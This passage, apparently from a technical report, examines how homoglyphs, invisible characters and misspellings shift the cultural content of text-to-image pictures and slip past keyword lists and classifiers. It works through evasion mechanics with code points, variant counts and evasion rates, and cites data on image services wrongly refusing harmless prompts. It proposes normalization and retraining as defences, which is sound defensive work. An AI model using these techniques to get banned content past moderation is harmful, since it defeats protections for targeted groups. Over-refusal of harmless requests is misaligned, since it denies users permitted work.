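Later research has mostly examined whole languages instead of single characters, and no published study appears to have repeated the homoglyph test on a generator from 2025 or 2026. DALL-E 2 has been retired, so nobody can rerun the examples on it.

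The closest later experiment is the one by Holtermann and colleagues. They wrote 1,539 English prompts for pictures of people from 171 cultures, had native speakers translate them into 13 other languages, and gave them to seven generators. A Finnish prompt might ask for a photo of a German person. If the generator follows the meaning, the person should look German, but if it follows the language, the picture may look Finnish. Their score is

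SoS = cos(*m*, *e*) − cos(*l*, *e*),

where *e* is the embedding of the picture, *m* is the average embedding of all pictures meant to show that culture, and *l* is the average embedding of all pictures from prompts in that language. With invented similarities of 0.70 to the German average and 0.75 to the Finnish one, the score is −0.05. A negative score means that the picture is closer to what the language usually produces than to what the prompt requests.

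Six of the seven generators had a negative average score, and Stable Diffusion XL had the lowest, at −0.048. Each of these six leaned strongly toward the language of the prompt in at least two languages. Here "strongly" means in the lowest quarter of scores for all combinations of generator and language, so some combinations would qualify even if every effect were small. The effect is clearer in the content of the pictures. More than 68% of the pictures that a version of Stable Diffusion made from Finnish prompts contained trees, and snowy forests were common.

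The Finnish result also shows why this experiment can't replace a homoglyph test. Finnish uses the Latin alphabet, so the effect must have come from its words rather than from a foreign script. A fully translated prompt gives the generator many more cues than one Greek letter in an English sentence. All seven generators were released before 2025.

The experiment casts doubt on the idea that a multilingual encoder is enough to solve the problem. Kandinsky 2.1 uses an encoder of the same type as the multilingual CLIP that showed no significant association with scripts, but its average score was −0.043, almost as low as Stable Diffusion XL's. AltDiffusion, which its developers trained in nine languages, was the exception among the seven, with an average of 0.05. Even AltDiffusion tended to follow the language of the prompt in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which were not among those nine.

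Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Where Culture Fades* that current generators often respond to prompts in other languages with pictures that are culturally neutral or lean toward English-speaking culture. The two models they analyzed closely had the cultural knowledge, but the prompts did not activate it enough. If a whole sentence in another language doesn't bring out a culture in such a generator, one letter probably won't either, though nobody has tested this.

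Tests of altered spelling leave the same gap. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) shows that character edits still make Stable Diffusion XL's pictures match their captions less closely, and that a more robust text encoder reduces this effect, but it does not measure cultural change. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), a broad benchmark, defines eight categories of altered text, including misspellings, added emojis and mixed languages, but not homoglyphs.

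In hosted services, the rewriting step adds another uncertainty. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, sent 8,960 prompts in 15 languages to three commercial generators. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, while GPT-Image-1.5 returned 52.6% of its rewritten prompts in languages other than English. They did not test prompts with a single foreign character, so it is unknown how often rewriting removes a homoglyph and how often it turns the letter into a plain word such as "Greek".

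Rewriting a prompt can also have an effect similar to that of a homoglyph. To test rewriting separately, Urman and colleagues gave original and rewritten prompts to two open generators that do not rewrite prompts themselves. For prompts set in Australia, kangaroos and the outback became characteristic of the pictures only when the generators received the rewritten prompts. A provider that finds a stereotyped picture should therefore read the rewritten prompt before attributing the stereotype to a foreign character in the original.

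A provider can run the missing test on its own generator, because the thirty prompts and the code from 2022 are public. It should add a control with a stray Latin letter, include cases where the homoglyph replaces a letter, and save the rewritten text with each picture. If the generator doesn't allow a fixed seed, the provider will need many more pictures per prompt to distinguish the effect from chance.

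### From a cultural shift to a hateful picture

Struppek and colleagues warn that someone could use homoglyphs to make a generator produce racist stereotypes. Their hypothetical examples link one ethnic group to a type of work or to obscene scenes. The warning is an inference from their results, because all thirty prompts they tested were neutral and nobody rated whether the pictures demeaned anyone.

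A high Relative Bias score shows that the picture moved toward a culture, but not how it portrays that culture's people. A dignified portrait of a Korean woman and an insulting caricature could be equally similar to a caption that says "Korean woman".

Urman and colleagues distinguish flattening from stereotyping. Flattening means that the same few features of a culture appear whatever the subject, and stereotyping means that those features are also clichés. In their data, rewritten prompts for Finland mentioned snow even when the request was about advertising or politics, which is a stereotype, but one that few Finns would call hateful.

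A foreign character can help determine who appears in a picture, and the rest of the prompt determines what they are doing or how they look. It is reasonable to infer that if the rest is degrading, the picture can be hateful even though the prompt never names a group. The foreign character hides only the target, so a filter can still find the degrading words if they are spelled normally. But a filter that treats those words as hateful only when a protected group is named beside them would let the prompt through. To catch it, the provider would have to judge the finished picture together with the prompt.

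Harm is harder to detect with neutral prompts because it may be a pattern across many ordinary portraits, as with the request for "an evil person". The 2022 results make such a pattern plausible for short prompts on the older generators, but they don't show how often an attempt to create one would succeed.

### Fault or feature

Struppek and colleagues also argue that the effect can help users move away from a biased default, and that they should be able to do so as long as the bias remains. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion favored Western culture, especially that of the United States, when a prompt did not specify a culture. Users could add a character from their own script to get people, buildings, food and clothing closer to what they know. The default persists. Urman and colleagues compared rewritten prompts for 31 combinations of country and language with rewritten prompts that named no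 country, and in all three systems the prompts for the United States differed least from those that named no country.

The main objection is that a user who wants a Greek city can ask for one. Anyone who reads the prompt can see the word "Greek", and its effect is easier to predict than that of a single letter. The letter ọ could produce Vietnamese or African features depending on the generator, so a user who wanted one might get the other. Any foreign character also adds associations the generator has learned about a culture, which may reflect how tourists see it.

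Researchers disagree about how much a prompt's script or language should affect the picture. Holtermann and colleagues argue that it depends on the subject. A picture of the president's house might reasonably vary with the user's language, while a medieval knight should look the same in any language. Shi and colleagues regard culturally neutral pictures as a failing and propose ways to make them more culturally specific. A provider that removed all sensitivity to script and language would therefore meet one group's idea of fairness but not the other's.

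The argument for treating the character's effect as a feature is strongest when the user chose the character and knows what it does. It doesn't apply to someone who unknowingly copied an altered prompt. A service could treat both users fairly by pointing out the foreign character and asking whether to keep it. Answering would take a few seconds for a Greek speaker who typed it on purpose, and the question would alert the person who copied the prompt before the generator drew anything.

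## Why keyword lists miss altered words

A keyword filter compares code points, so it misses a banned word if even one code point differs from the list entry. People already exploit this on social media. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes posts in which people deliberately misspelled offensive words or put punctuation marks inside them. The same changes can get a word past an image service's prompt filter, but the generator must still produce the intended picture from the altered word.

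### One banned word in five spellings

Suppose a provider bans the word "banana". The list stores it as a sequence of six code points, and the filter checks whether that sequence appears anywhere in the prompt. The table shows the ordinary spelling and four altered ones.

| Change | What a reader sees | Stored code points |
|---|---|---|
| None | banana | 0062 0061 006E 0061 006E 0061 |
| Cyrillic letter in place of the first a | banana | 0062 0430 006E 0061 006E 0061 |
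| Zero-width space after the first n | banana | 0062 0061 006E 200B 0061 006E 0061 |
| Misspelling | bananna | 0062 0061 006E 0061 006E 006E 0061 |
| Hyphen after the first n | ban-ana | 0062 0061 006E 002D 0061 006E 0061 |

The comparison fails at the second code point for the word with the Cyrillic letter, where it has 0430 instead of 0061. It fails at the fourth for the words with the zero-width space and the hyphen. The misspelled word matches for five code points and fails at the sixth, where it has an extra n instead of the final a. An exact comparison requires every code point to match, so the keyword list misses all four altered words.

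Some filters also catch other forms of a listed word. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes the keyword list that screens prompts for NVIDIA's video generators. The software uses a dictionary to reduce each word to its root before comparing it with the list, so an entry for "banana" would also catch "bananas". But the misspelling "bananna" isn't in the dictionary, so the software can't reduce it to "banana" and the word still passes.

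### Why listing the variants doesn't work

The provider could add the altered spellings to the list. If the first letter of a word has *k*₁ look-alikes, the second has *k*₂ and so on up to the last letter, *n*, the number of altered spellings is

(1 + *k*₁)(1 + *k*₂) … (1 + *k*ₙ) − 1.

The 1 in each bracket represents an unchanged letter, and the final subtraction removes the ordinary spelling. With three look-alikes for each letter, "banana" has 4⁶ − 1 = 4,095 altered spellings, and a ten-letter word has more than a million. Each of the five gaps between the letters of "banana" can also contain a zero-width space, which multiplies the 4,096 spellings, including the ordinary one, by 2⁵, or 32. Subtracting the unaltered word leaves 131,071 altered versions.

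A computer can store that many strings, but the list would still be incomplete, because someone could put any number of zero-width spaces between two letters. It is more practical to repair the text before comparing it with the list, since a table that maps each look-alike back to its Latin letter would need only nine entries for b, a and n.

Misspellings are harder to list because some of them are real words. *ProTIP* (2024) gives the example of "a red ball" becoming "a red bell" when one letter changes. A provider that banned "ball" and every word one letter away from it would also block "bell", "wall" and "tall".

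The provider also can't block every word that mixes alphabets, because such words can arise by accident. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) counts 359 look-alike errors in a test set of Uzbek text that software had read from scanned pages. About half were single letters, but 21.4% affected several positions. Someone who copies a phrase from such a document into a prompt may not notice the foreign letters.

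### The two conditions for evasion

An altered word defeats a keyword list only if the list misses the word and the generator still draws the intended object. In an invented example, the list misses 90 of 100 altered prompts, and the generator draws the banned object for 30 of those 90. The evasion rate is 30%, but testing the list alone would give 90%.

An altered word can also spoil the picture, because its unfamiliar tokens change the embedding. For example, a Cyrillic letter in the prompt removed Big Ben from DALL-E 2's pictures. Gao and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on prompts with about two look-alike characters, chosen to do the most damage. Human raters found that the picture fit the prompt clearly less well in more than three quarters of cases.

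However, a spoiled picture is weak protection because the user can try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) tests the hypothesis that the more someone alters a text, the less often a detector will flag it, but also the less often its audience will understand it. The researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each one with seven methods at five strengths, which gave 700 altered sentences. They then had seven language models restore the altered words and, in a separate task, decide whether each sentence contained misinformation.

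The team analyzed GPT-4o-mini in most detail, and the results depended on how it altered the words. When the team changed words into misspellings that aren't real words, the model restored most of them and still flagged more than 80% of the sentences at the highest strength, with about half the words altered. Code words avoided detection more often, and an average of 2.7 per sentence let half the sentences pass. But the model could restore a single code word only 40% of the time.

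The experiment used language models in place of human readers and didn't involve hate or pictures, but it suggests why a keyword list is a poor match for a modern generator. A language model that can restore a misspelled word can often recognize the forbidden content too, so misspelling gains the user little when such a model screens the prompts. A keyword list can't restore misspelled words, so if it is the only filter in front of a generator that can, a misspelled word may get past the list and still produce the intended picture.

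### Do newer generators recover the meaning?

According to *oboro* (2025), newer generators often supplement CLIP with a larger text encoder, such as Google's T5 or Gemma language models. The training data for these models probably included many misspelled words, so they should be better than CLIP at recovering the meaning of an altered prompt.

Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, provide some evidence for this from image search. They made small changes to 190 search queries, such as typing errors, capital letters or extra punctuation, and measured how much each change reordered the results among about a million video frames. Of the seven CLIP versions they compared, the two most stable were one that used the language model Llama 3 as its text encoder and one that had received extra training on altered characters.

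Both were affected, and even punctuation could change the order of the results across the models. The version with Llama 3 also did poorly when the researchers reduced queries to keywords, so using a language model doesn't make an encoder more robust to every kind of change. The study didn't test homoglyphs, and finding an existing picture is a different task from generating a new one.

The language model that processes prompts in many hosted services may also recover the meaning of altered words. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) reports that such a model handles every prompt in Nano-Banana-2.1, GPT-Image-2.5 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image. To measure how much this step can contribute, it tests two image-editing models from Alibaba's cloud service that let developers turn prompt rewriting off. The models had to write the answer to a question into a box on a picture. They scored 80% or higher on most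 sets of questions with rewriting on, but left the box empty every time with it off.

The image models could therefore draw an answer they had not worked out themselves, as long as the rewritten prompt supplied it. Rewriting could also correct an altered word. If the language model changes "bananna" to "banana", the image model receives a familiar word. The language model won't always make the correction, since *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular language models recognize many look-alike characters but not all.

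Misspelled prompts still cause trouble for recent generators in at least one task, drawing lettering. When prompts in *Imag-Eval* (2026) contained typing errors, the lettering usually differed more from what the prompt specified, and in 30% of cases the generators introduced different spelling errors. This result concerns lettering, and a generator that misspells "bananna" on a sign might still draw the fruit correctly.

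The evidence suggests that newer systems recover altered words more often, but none of these studies measured how often a current generator draws the right object from an altered word. Until a provider has tested its own generator, it is safer to assume that a misspelling a person can easily read will still produce the intended picture.

### Trained classifiers can fail too

A trained text classifier should handle misspellings better than a keyword list because it doesn't need an exact match, but it can still miss them. Most classifiers learn which tokens tend to appear in forbidden text. An altered word may be split into tokens that rarely appeared in training, which leaves the classifier little basis for its score.

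*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured this effect on a detector of AI-written text. The detector caught every unaltered sample. When look-alikes replaced 5% of the characters, it missed 13% of the samples, and at 20% it missed 41%. Replacing more than 20% made no further difference. Because the detector was built to identify AI-written text rather than hateful text, these rates don't carry over to a hate filter, but the problem with tokens does.

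In *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier's remaining failures on a hate-speech test came from altered spellings. It scored only 0.41 out of 1 on hateful text with spaces inserted into words. On a separate set of 520 prompts, replacing letters with similar-looking digits and symbols lowered its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, from 0.496 to 0.415. The classifier's training data had included this kind of alteration, so training on altered text had not fully solved the problem.

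In *All You Need is "Leet"*, Kahu and Ahuja (2025) tested several ways of altering hateful tweets. They report that the most effective one moved 86.8% of the tweets out of the "toxic" range of Google's Perspective API or left them without a score, and got 68.2% past HateSonar, an open-source detector. About 7 points of the 86.8% were tweets without a score, which a provider could send to a reviewer instead of letting through. The figures are probably out of date, since the tweets are from 2014 and 2015 and the paper cites nothing newer than 2019. Kahu and Ahuja also did not systematically test whether people could still read the altered tweets.

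Some classifiers share this weakness more than others. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* describes ByT5, a model that reads text as bytes, as markedly more robust to noise than models that use tokens. Changing one letter leaves the bytes for the rest of the word the same, although a Cyrillic letter has different bytes from the Latin letter it replaces.

The problem also occurs in writing systems that aren't alphabets. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests how well language models moderate text with altered Chinese characters. It keeps the content of each text the same and separates changes to the words that make it harmful from changes to the words around them. A provider can use the same design in any language to find out whether a classifier fails because the harmful word is altered or because the characters around it are.

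### The keyword filter in T2I-RiskyPrompt

A keyword list can do very well on prompts with ordinary spelling. Zhang and colleagues used their benchmark of risky prompts to test several filters placed in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated two pictures from each prompt and counted the prompt as risky if at least one picture showed forbidden content. The table gives the average over the benchmark's 14 subcategories.

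| Filter | What it checks | Prompts that still led to a risky picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 79.0% |
| Keyword lists | Words in the prompt | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | Embedding of the prompt | 17.0% |
| Q16, an image classifier | Picture | 51.0% |
| Image classifier for sexual content | Picture | 66.2% |
| All four filters together | Prompt and picture | 8.9% |

The keyword filter recognized 92.9% of the risky prompts on average. It has 14 lists with 1,082 entries in all. Most lists have about 20 entries, but the list of logos has 440, the list of political figures 202 and the list of cartoon characters 198.

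These results are close to a best case because the keywords came from the benchmark itself. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o extract keywords from the risky prompts and, for most subcategories, kept the 20 or so most frequent. For logos, cartoon characters and political figures, they listed every name that appeared, which helps explain why the filter caught 100% of the prompts about logos and cartoon characters. It caught only 69.2% in the miscellaneous illegal activities subcategory, where the wording varies more. The team built its own lists because existing ones didn't cover the benchmark's range of risks, so a provider using a list from another source should expect weaker results.

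The filter also caught far fewer prompts when other strings replaced the listed words, even though the generator still produced risky pictures from them. The text classifier caught many of these prompts because their embeddings stayed close to the forbidden meaning.

The benchmark doesn't cover hate, so the 92.9% can't serve as an estimate for hateful prompts. There are two reasons to expect a lower figure for them. A list can include a logo's name, but a provider can't ban the name of a religious or ethnic group, because it also appears in many harmless prompts. Some hateful requests also contain no objectionable word.

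### Harmless prompts that contain a listed word

The lists that Zhang and colleagues published include "clown", "ants", "store" and "bag". Those words helped recognize risky prompts in the benchmark, but a service that used them would block a request for a bag of apples. The benchmark has no harmless prompts, so the test could not show how often the lists would block them. A filter that also looks for listed words inside longer ones can block even more harmless prompts. For example, if "ban" were listed, the filter would block "banana".

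*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often image services refuse harmless requests. The researchers used language models to write 4,600 prompts that sound risky but are harmless, such as a request for a Minecraft tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks. On a subset of 1,800 prompts, average refusal rates ranged from 2.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to 51.7% for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. The researchers also used a language model to turn each prompt in this subset into a harmful one. Of the nine prompt categories, discrimination is the closest to hate.

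| Service | Harmless discrimination prompts refused | Harmful discrimination prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 13.0% | 23.2% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 34.5% | 58.8% |

Most services that refused more harmful prompts in this category also refused more harmless ones. In the category for illegal activities, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT and FLUX1.1 Pro refused the harmless versions more often than the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute wrongful refusals partly to systems that rely heavily on sensitive words and ignore context.

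The experiment tested whole services, including their image checks, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from keyword lists. The rates are also higher than ordinary users would see, because Cheng and colleagues kept only difficult prompts, which another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse. They tested DALL-E 3, which has since been retired, so newer services may do better.

### What still speaks for keyword lists

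Looking up a few dozen words takes far less computing than running a language model, so a provider can check every prompt. The provider can also add a new slur to the list within minutes, without collecting examples or retraining anything.

A keyword list's decisions are also easy to explain. The record of a blocked prompt can include the matched word, so a reviewer handling a complaint can quickly see whether the filter blocked an innocent phrase. A classifier's score of 0.83 doesn't show why the prompt was blocked. Showing the matched word to the user is less wise, because someone with bad intentions would then know which word to respell.

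The NVIDIA system uses its keyword list as a first check and rejects the whole prompt if it finds a banned word. A language model trained to recognize unsafe requests then checks prompts for meanings the list can't capture, and another classifier examines the finished video. Because the list only has to stop plain requests, it can be limited to words with almost no harmless use, which reduces wrongful refusals.

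A provider can also apply the keyword list to the rewritten prompt. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes an image generator with a built-in prompt rewriter, recommends identifying unsafe requests at the rewriting stage. The list will catch "bananna" if the rewriter corrects the spelling, but not if it writes "a curved yellow fruit".

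## Cleaning the text and retraining the text encoder

A provider can undo many alterations by normalizing the prompt, which means rewriting it into one standard form, before any filter reads it. Normalization can turn look-alike letters back into ordinary ones and remove invisible characters. A provider that controls its generator's text encoder can also retrain the encoder so that a foreign letter no longer changes the picture.

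### The cleaning procedure

A cleaning program can treat each prompt in this order:

1. Save the raw text exactly as it arrived.
2. Remove invisible characters, or flag them where the language may need them.
3. Replace look-alike letters with the help of a confusables table, which pairs each look-alike with the letter it imitates.
4. Apply NFKC, one of the four normalization forms that the Unicode standard defines.
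5. Check both the raw text and the cleaned text.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) used steps 2 to 4 in the same order to clean texts for detectors of AI-written text.

Suppose someone alters the word "banana" in three ways. They replace the b with a fullwidth b, a wide form used alongside Chinese or Japanese characters. They also replace the first a with a Cyrillic one and insert a zero-width space after the first n.

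| Stage | Code points |
|---|---|
| Raw text | FF42 0430 006E 200B 0061 006E 0061 |
| After removing invisible characters | FF42 0430 006E 0061 006E 0061 |
| After mapping look-alikes | FF42 0061 006E 0061 006E 0061 |
| After NFKC | 0062 0061 006E 0061 006E 0061 |

The cleaned word has the same six code points as the entry on the keyword list, so an exact comparison now finds it. Skipping any one of the three repairs would leave an alteration in place. The procedure does not correct "bananna" or "ban-ana", because both contain only ordinary characters.

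A short confusables table may not list the mathematical bold alpha (U+1D6C2), so step 3 leaves it unchanged. NFKC then turns it into a normal Greek alpha (U+03B1), which still isn't a Latin letter. Repeating step 3 after NFKC solves the problem.

The raw text remains useful after cleaning because it shows which characters changed and where, which helps an investigator trace the alteration. Classifiers should score both versions, because cleaning can hide something that was plain in the original. For example, it could turn a Russian insult into a mixture of alphabets that a Russian-language classifier no longer recognizes.

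### Why NFKC leaves a Cyrillic letter in place

NFKC merges characters that count as variants of the same abstract character. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) gives examples such as circled digits, superscripts, and letters in a different width or font. NFKC breaks each character into its simplest equivalent parts, puts any accents in a fixed order, and then recombines letters and accents where it can. For example, it replaces a fullwidth b with an ordinary b.

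The Cyrillic а has no such equivalent. It is a different letter from the Latin a, and merging the two would corrupt Russian text. NFKC also keeps the zero-width space.

Accented letters survive NFKC for another reason. It splits Å into an A and a ring, then recombines them. The same happens to ọ, the letter that made DALL-E 2's pictures look Vietnamese. A cleaning program could delete all accents, but that would also change "café" and many people's names.

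The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because it removes some distinctions that carry meaning. It can therefore change the lettering that an image prompt specifies. If a teacher asks for a blackboard that reads "5² = 25", NFKC changes the equation to "52 = 25".

### One text for the filter and the generator

If the filter checks the cleaned prompt but the generator receives the raw one, the altered character can still affect the image. For example, the filter approves "A city in bright sunshine" in Latin letters, but the generator receives the version with the Greek A and, if it is as sensitive as DALL-E 2 was, draws a Greek city.

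It is worse to make the opposite mistake and filter the raw prompt but send the cleaned one to the generator. An altered keyword then passes the filter, and the cleaning program restores it, so the generator receives the banned word spelled correctly.

The provider can avoid both mistakes by giving the generator only text that the filters have checked. It can still preserve the teacher's equation by sending the generator the version from before NFKC, as long as the filters have checked that version too.

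The provider should clean the prompt after the service has assembled all of it, for instance from a template and the user's words. According to the Unicode Consortium, joining two normalized strings can produce an unnormalized one, because an accent at the start of the second may attach to the last letter of the first. If a language model rewrites the prompt, the provider should also clean the text before that step, because rewriting may remove evidence of alteration.

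### A short table or Unicode's full list

The Unicode Consortium publishes a large confusables list as part of Unicode Technical Standard #39, or UTS #39. The current version is the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). It defines a procedure for deciding whether two strings look alike, which converts each string into a "skeleton". For text that runs from left to right, the procedure has four steps:

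1. Split accented characters into letters and accents.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with the standard representative of its look-alike group.
4. Split accented characters again.

Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. The ordinary "banana" and a copy with a Cyrillic а and a zero-width space have the same skeleton, so a provider can find altered keywords by comparing the skeletons of the prompt's words with those of the listed keywords.

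However, a skeleton is unsuitable as a prompt. The digit 1 and the lowercase l belong to the same group, so "11 candles" becomes "ll candles". The Unicode Consortium compares skeletons to hash codes and says they are not meant for display. The data used to compute skeletons can also change between versions of Unicode, so a provider that stores the skeletons of its keywords has to recompute them after an update.

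For text that the generator will receive, a shorter table may be safer. Shill and Nandi compared a short table with the full list on nine detectors of AI-written text. The short table has 47 pairs, 26 starting from a Cyrillic letter and 19 from a Greek one. From the full list, they used the 1,861 entries that lead to a plain Latin letter or another basic keyboard character. The test texts came from two English collections, RAID and DetectRL, with 2,160 unaltered documents from each.

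| Result | 47 pairs | Full UTS #39 list |
|---|---|---|
| Altered characters restored in RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Altered characters restored in DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered RAID documents changed | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Unaltered DetectRL documents changed | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Detectors that wrongly accused more human writers | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full list restored more characters but also changed more unaltered texts. It maps many characters to the same letter, so a look-alike of the capital I can become a lowercase l. As a result, four detectors misclassified more unaltered human writing as AI-written, though that count doesn't measure the size of the increase.

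The 99.3% is close to a best case, because the 47 pairs cover nearly all the characters that RAID's alterations use. Even so, Shill and Nandi exactly restored only 31% of the documents that contained look-alikes. The main reason was one missing pair, for a Cyrillic letter that resembles the capital I, and a single gap like this can hide a keyword.

The 61.8% for DetectRL is a better guide to what happens when someone uses characters the table's makers didn't expect. Struppek and colleagues tested five versions of the letter o in Stable Diffusion, and the short table would replace only the Greek and Cyrillic ones. A provider should therefore add to the table the characters that change pictures in its own generator.

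Cleaning also reduced false positives. One of the nine detectors wrongly flagged 98.5% of human-written documents after Shill and Nandi inserted zero-width characters, and cleaning brought the rate back to 1.0%. It might likewise prevent false positives when people unknowingly paste invisible characters into their prompts.

Applying these results to image prompts is an inference. The share of letters restored should be fairly similar for prompts, because it depends on the characters and not on what the detector is looking for. The rate of false accusations may differ, since a hate classifier could react differently to a changed letter. The documents also had at least 30 words, and a shorter prompt has fewer characters that a table could wrongly change.

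### Clean the input but keep the training data raw

A provider that trains its own classifier could also clean the training examples, but Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DeBERTa-ConPara* that this can hurt performance. They trained a detector of AI-written text on raw examples and again on cleaned ones, then tested each version with raw and cleaned input. The table gives the share of AI-written texts that each version caught with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate.

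| Training examples | Input in use | AI-written texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.52% |
| Cleaned | Raw | 79.48% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.57% |

The detector did worst when it was trained on cleaned texts and tested on raw ones. It caught only 11.05% of texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw texts raised these figures to 85.78% and 73.80%. When the training and test texts were both cleaned, the detector caught 96.98% of each kind, the same share as for unaltered texts.

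Cleaning the training examples turned altered texts into exact copies of the originals, and the software then discarded the duplicates. This reduced a sample of 1,892 texts from RAID to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%. The detector's training data no longer contained any homoglyphs or zero-width spaces, but it was also smaller, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Mady and colleagues trained each version only once. When they trained one version three times with different random starts, the results differed by up to 10.68 percentage points. The gap between 94.52% and 96.57% could therefore be chance, but the drop to 79.48% is harder to attribute to chance.

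For an image service, the results suggest training the classifier on prompts that include altered ones, then cleaning each submitted prompt before classifying it. This too is an inference from detectors of AI-written text. Cleaning appears to reduce accuracy on ordinary English very little. In collections without altered characters, it left two standard measures of accuracy unchanged to four decimal places.

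### People who write in several scripts

Shill and Nandi, like Mady and colleagues, worked only with English, and their methods can damage text in other languages. In the prompt "a postcard of Москва", which uses the Russian name for Moscow, the 47-pair table would replace the М, о, с and а but leave the к and в. The word would look almost the same but would mix two alphabets, which is the problem that cleaning is supposed to fix.

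To prevent this, the provider can apply the table only to words that mix scripts. UTS #39 defines a string as mixed-script if there is no script in which all its characters can appear. The word "banana" with a Cyrillic а is mixed-script because the b is only Latin and the а is only Cyrillic. All six letters of "Москва" are Cyrillic, so the provider leaves the word unchanged.

The test counts punctuation and other characters that many scripts share as part of every script, so they don't make a word mixed. It also allows for languages that normally combine scripts. For example, Chinese characters and the two Japanese syllabaries all count as Japanese, so an ordinary Japanese sentence passes.

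The Unicode Consortium wrote these rules for identifiers, such as domain names, not for general text. The whole prompt about Moscow would fail the test because it combines English and Russian words. Testing one word at a time avoids that false alarm but misses some alterations. The Greek A in the prompt for a sunny city is a word by itself, so it doesn't mix scripts. The letters ọ and Å also pass because Unicode classifies them as Latin.

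A whole word in one script can also look like a word in another. The Consortium gives the example of "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters. It warns that a search for such words will flag many legitimate ones, and recommends considering the context. For example, a Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" may be appropriate in a Russian domain name, but it is suspicious before ".com".

A provider could adapt this idea by flagging a foreign word if the rest of the prompt is in Latin letters and every letter of the word has a Latin look-alike in the table. The rule would flag the Greek A but not "Москва". It would also flag "роса", the Russian word for dew, because all four of its letters have Latin look-alikes. Asking the user about a flagged word is therefore safer than replacing it silently.

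Invisible characters need similar care. In Persian, inserting a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) into the word for "names of" changes its meaning to "a letter". In Sinhala, the usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner, and the first part of the name looks wrong without it. The cleaning program used by Mady and colleagues removes all such characters, so it would damage both the Persian word for "a letter" and the Sinhala name.

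UTS #39 describes the positions where the zero-width joiner and non-joiner have a legitimate use, such as where a non-joiner breaks the connection between two letters of a cursive script. A provider can keep them in those positions and inside emoji, and remove them between Latin letters. The rules still leave gaps, because most of the sequences they permit in Tamil look the same with or without the joiner.

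### Blocking, mapping or warning

Struppek and colleagues suggest that providers scan prompts for non-Latin characters and then block the request, inform the user or map the characters to valid ones. They point out that these measures can stop people from using names and places that have no Latin spelling.

| Response | English prompt with one Cyrillic letter inside a word | English prompt with a Russian place name | Prompt that an app sends automatically |
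|---|---|---|---|
| Block | The user gets no picture | The user gets no picture | The app receives an error |
| Map silently | The user gets a picture from the repaired prompt | The name may end up in two alphabets | The app's operator doesn't learn of the change |
| Warn and ask | The user can accept the repair | The user can keep the name | Nobody may be there to answer |

Blocking every prompt with a listed character would turn away many innocent people. In the RAID test, the short table would have blocked 2.8% of the unaltered documents and the full list 15.3%. The rate for prompts is unknown. It is probably lower because many prompts are short, but it would be higher among people who regularly write in more than one script.

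Silent mapping works well for an English word with one foreign letter, because the letter is almost never there for a legitimate reason. The provider should still return the cleaned prompt with the picture, as Microsoft did with its rewritten prompts, so that a user whose text was damaged by the cleaning can see why the picture is wrong.

A warning is suitable when the letter may be deliberate, as in роса. Someone who altered the prompt on purpose learns little from the warning because they already know about the letter. For automatic requests, the service can repair the mixed words, leave complete foreign words unchanged and include a notice in its reply.

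None of these responses requires the provider to assume bad intent. The provider can draw the cleaned prompt if it is harmless, or block it for the same reason as any other forbidden request if it breaks the rules.

### Homoglyph unlearning

Struppek and colleagues also developed a method they call homoglyph unlearning, which makes the text encoder treat a look-alike character from another script as the Latin letter it resembles. It changes only the encoder, because retraining the image model as well would take much more computation. The new encoder has to produce nearly the same embeddings as the old one for ordinary prompts, since the image model was trained on the old encoder's embeddings.

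The method starts with two identical copies of the encoder. One copy, *E*, stays fixed and acts as the teacher. Training changes the other copy, *E′*, to reduce this loss:

*L* = −(1/|*B*|) Σ *S*(*E*(*z*), *E′*(*z*)) − Σₕ (1/|*Bₕ*|) Σ *S*(*E*(*z′*), *E′*(*z′* ⊕ *h*))

*S* is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, *B* is a batch of ordinary English prompts *z*, and |*B*| is the number of prompts in it. The first term is the negative of the average similarity between the two encoders' embeddings of ordinary prompts. Lowering this term keeps the new encoder close to the old one, so the generator still follows ordinary prompts.

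The rest of the formula covers the homoglyphs. For each homoglyph *h*, training uses a batch *Bₕ* of English prompts *z′*. The expression *z′* ⊕ *h* is the same prompt with one Latin letter replaced by *h*. The fixed encoder embeds the original prompt, and the new encoder embeds the altered one. Training brings the two embeddings closer until the homoglyph has almost no effect on the new encoder's output.

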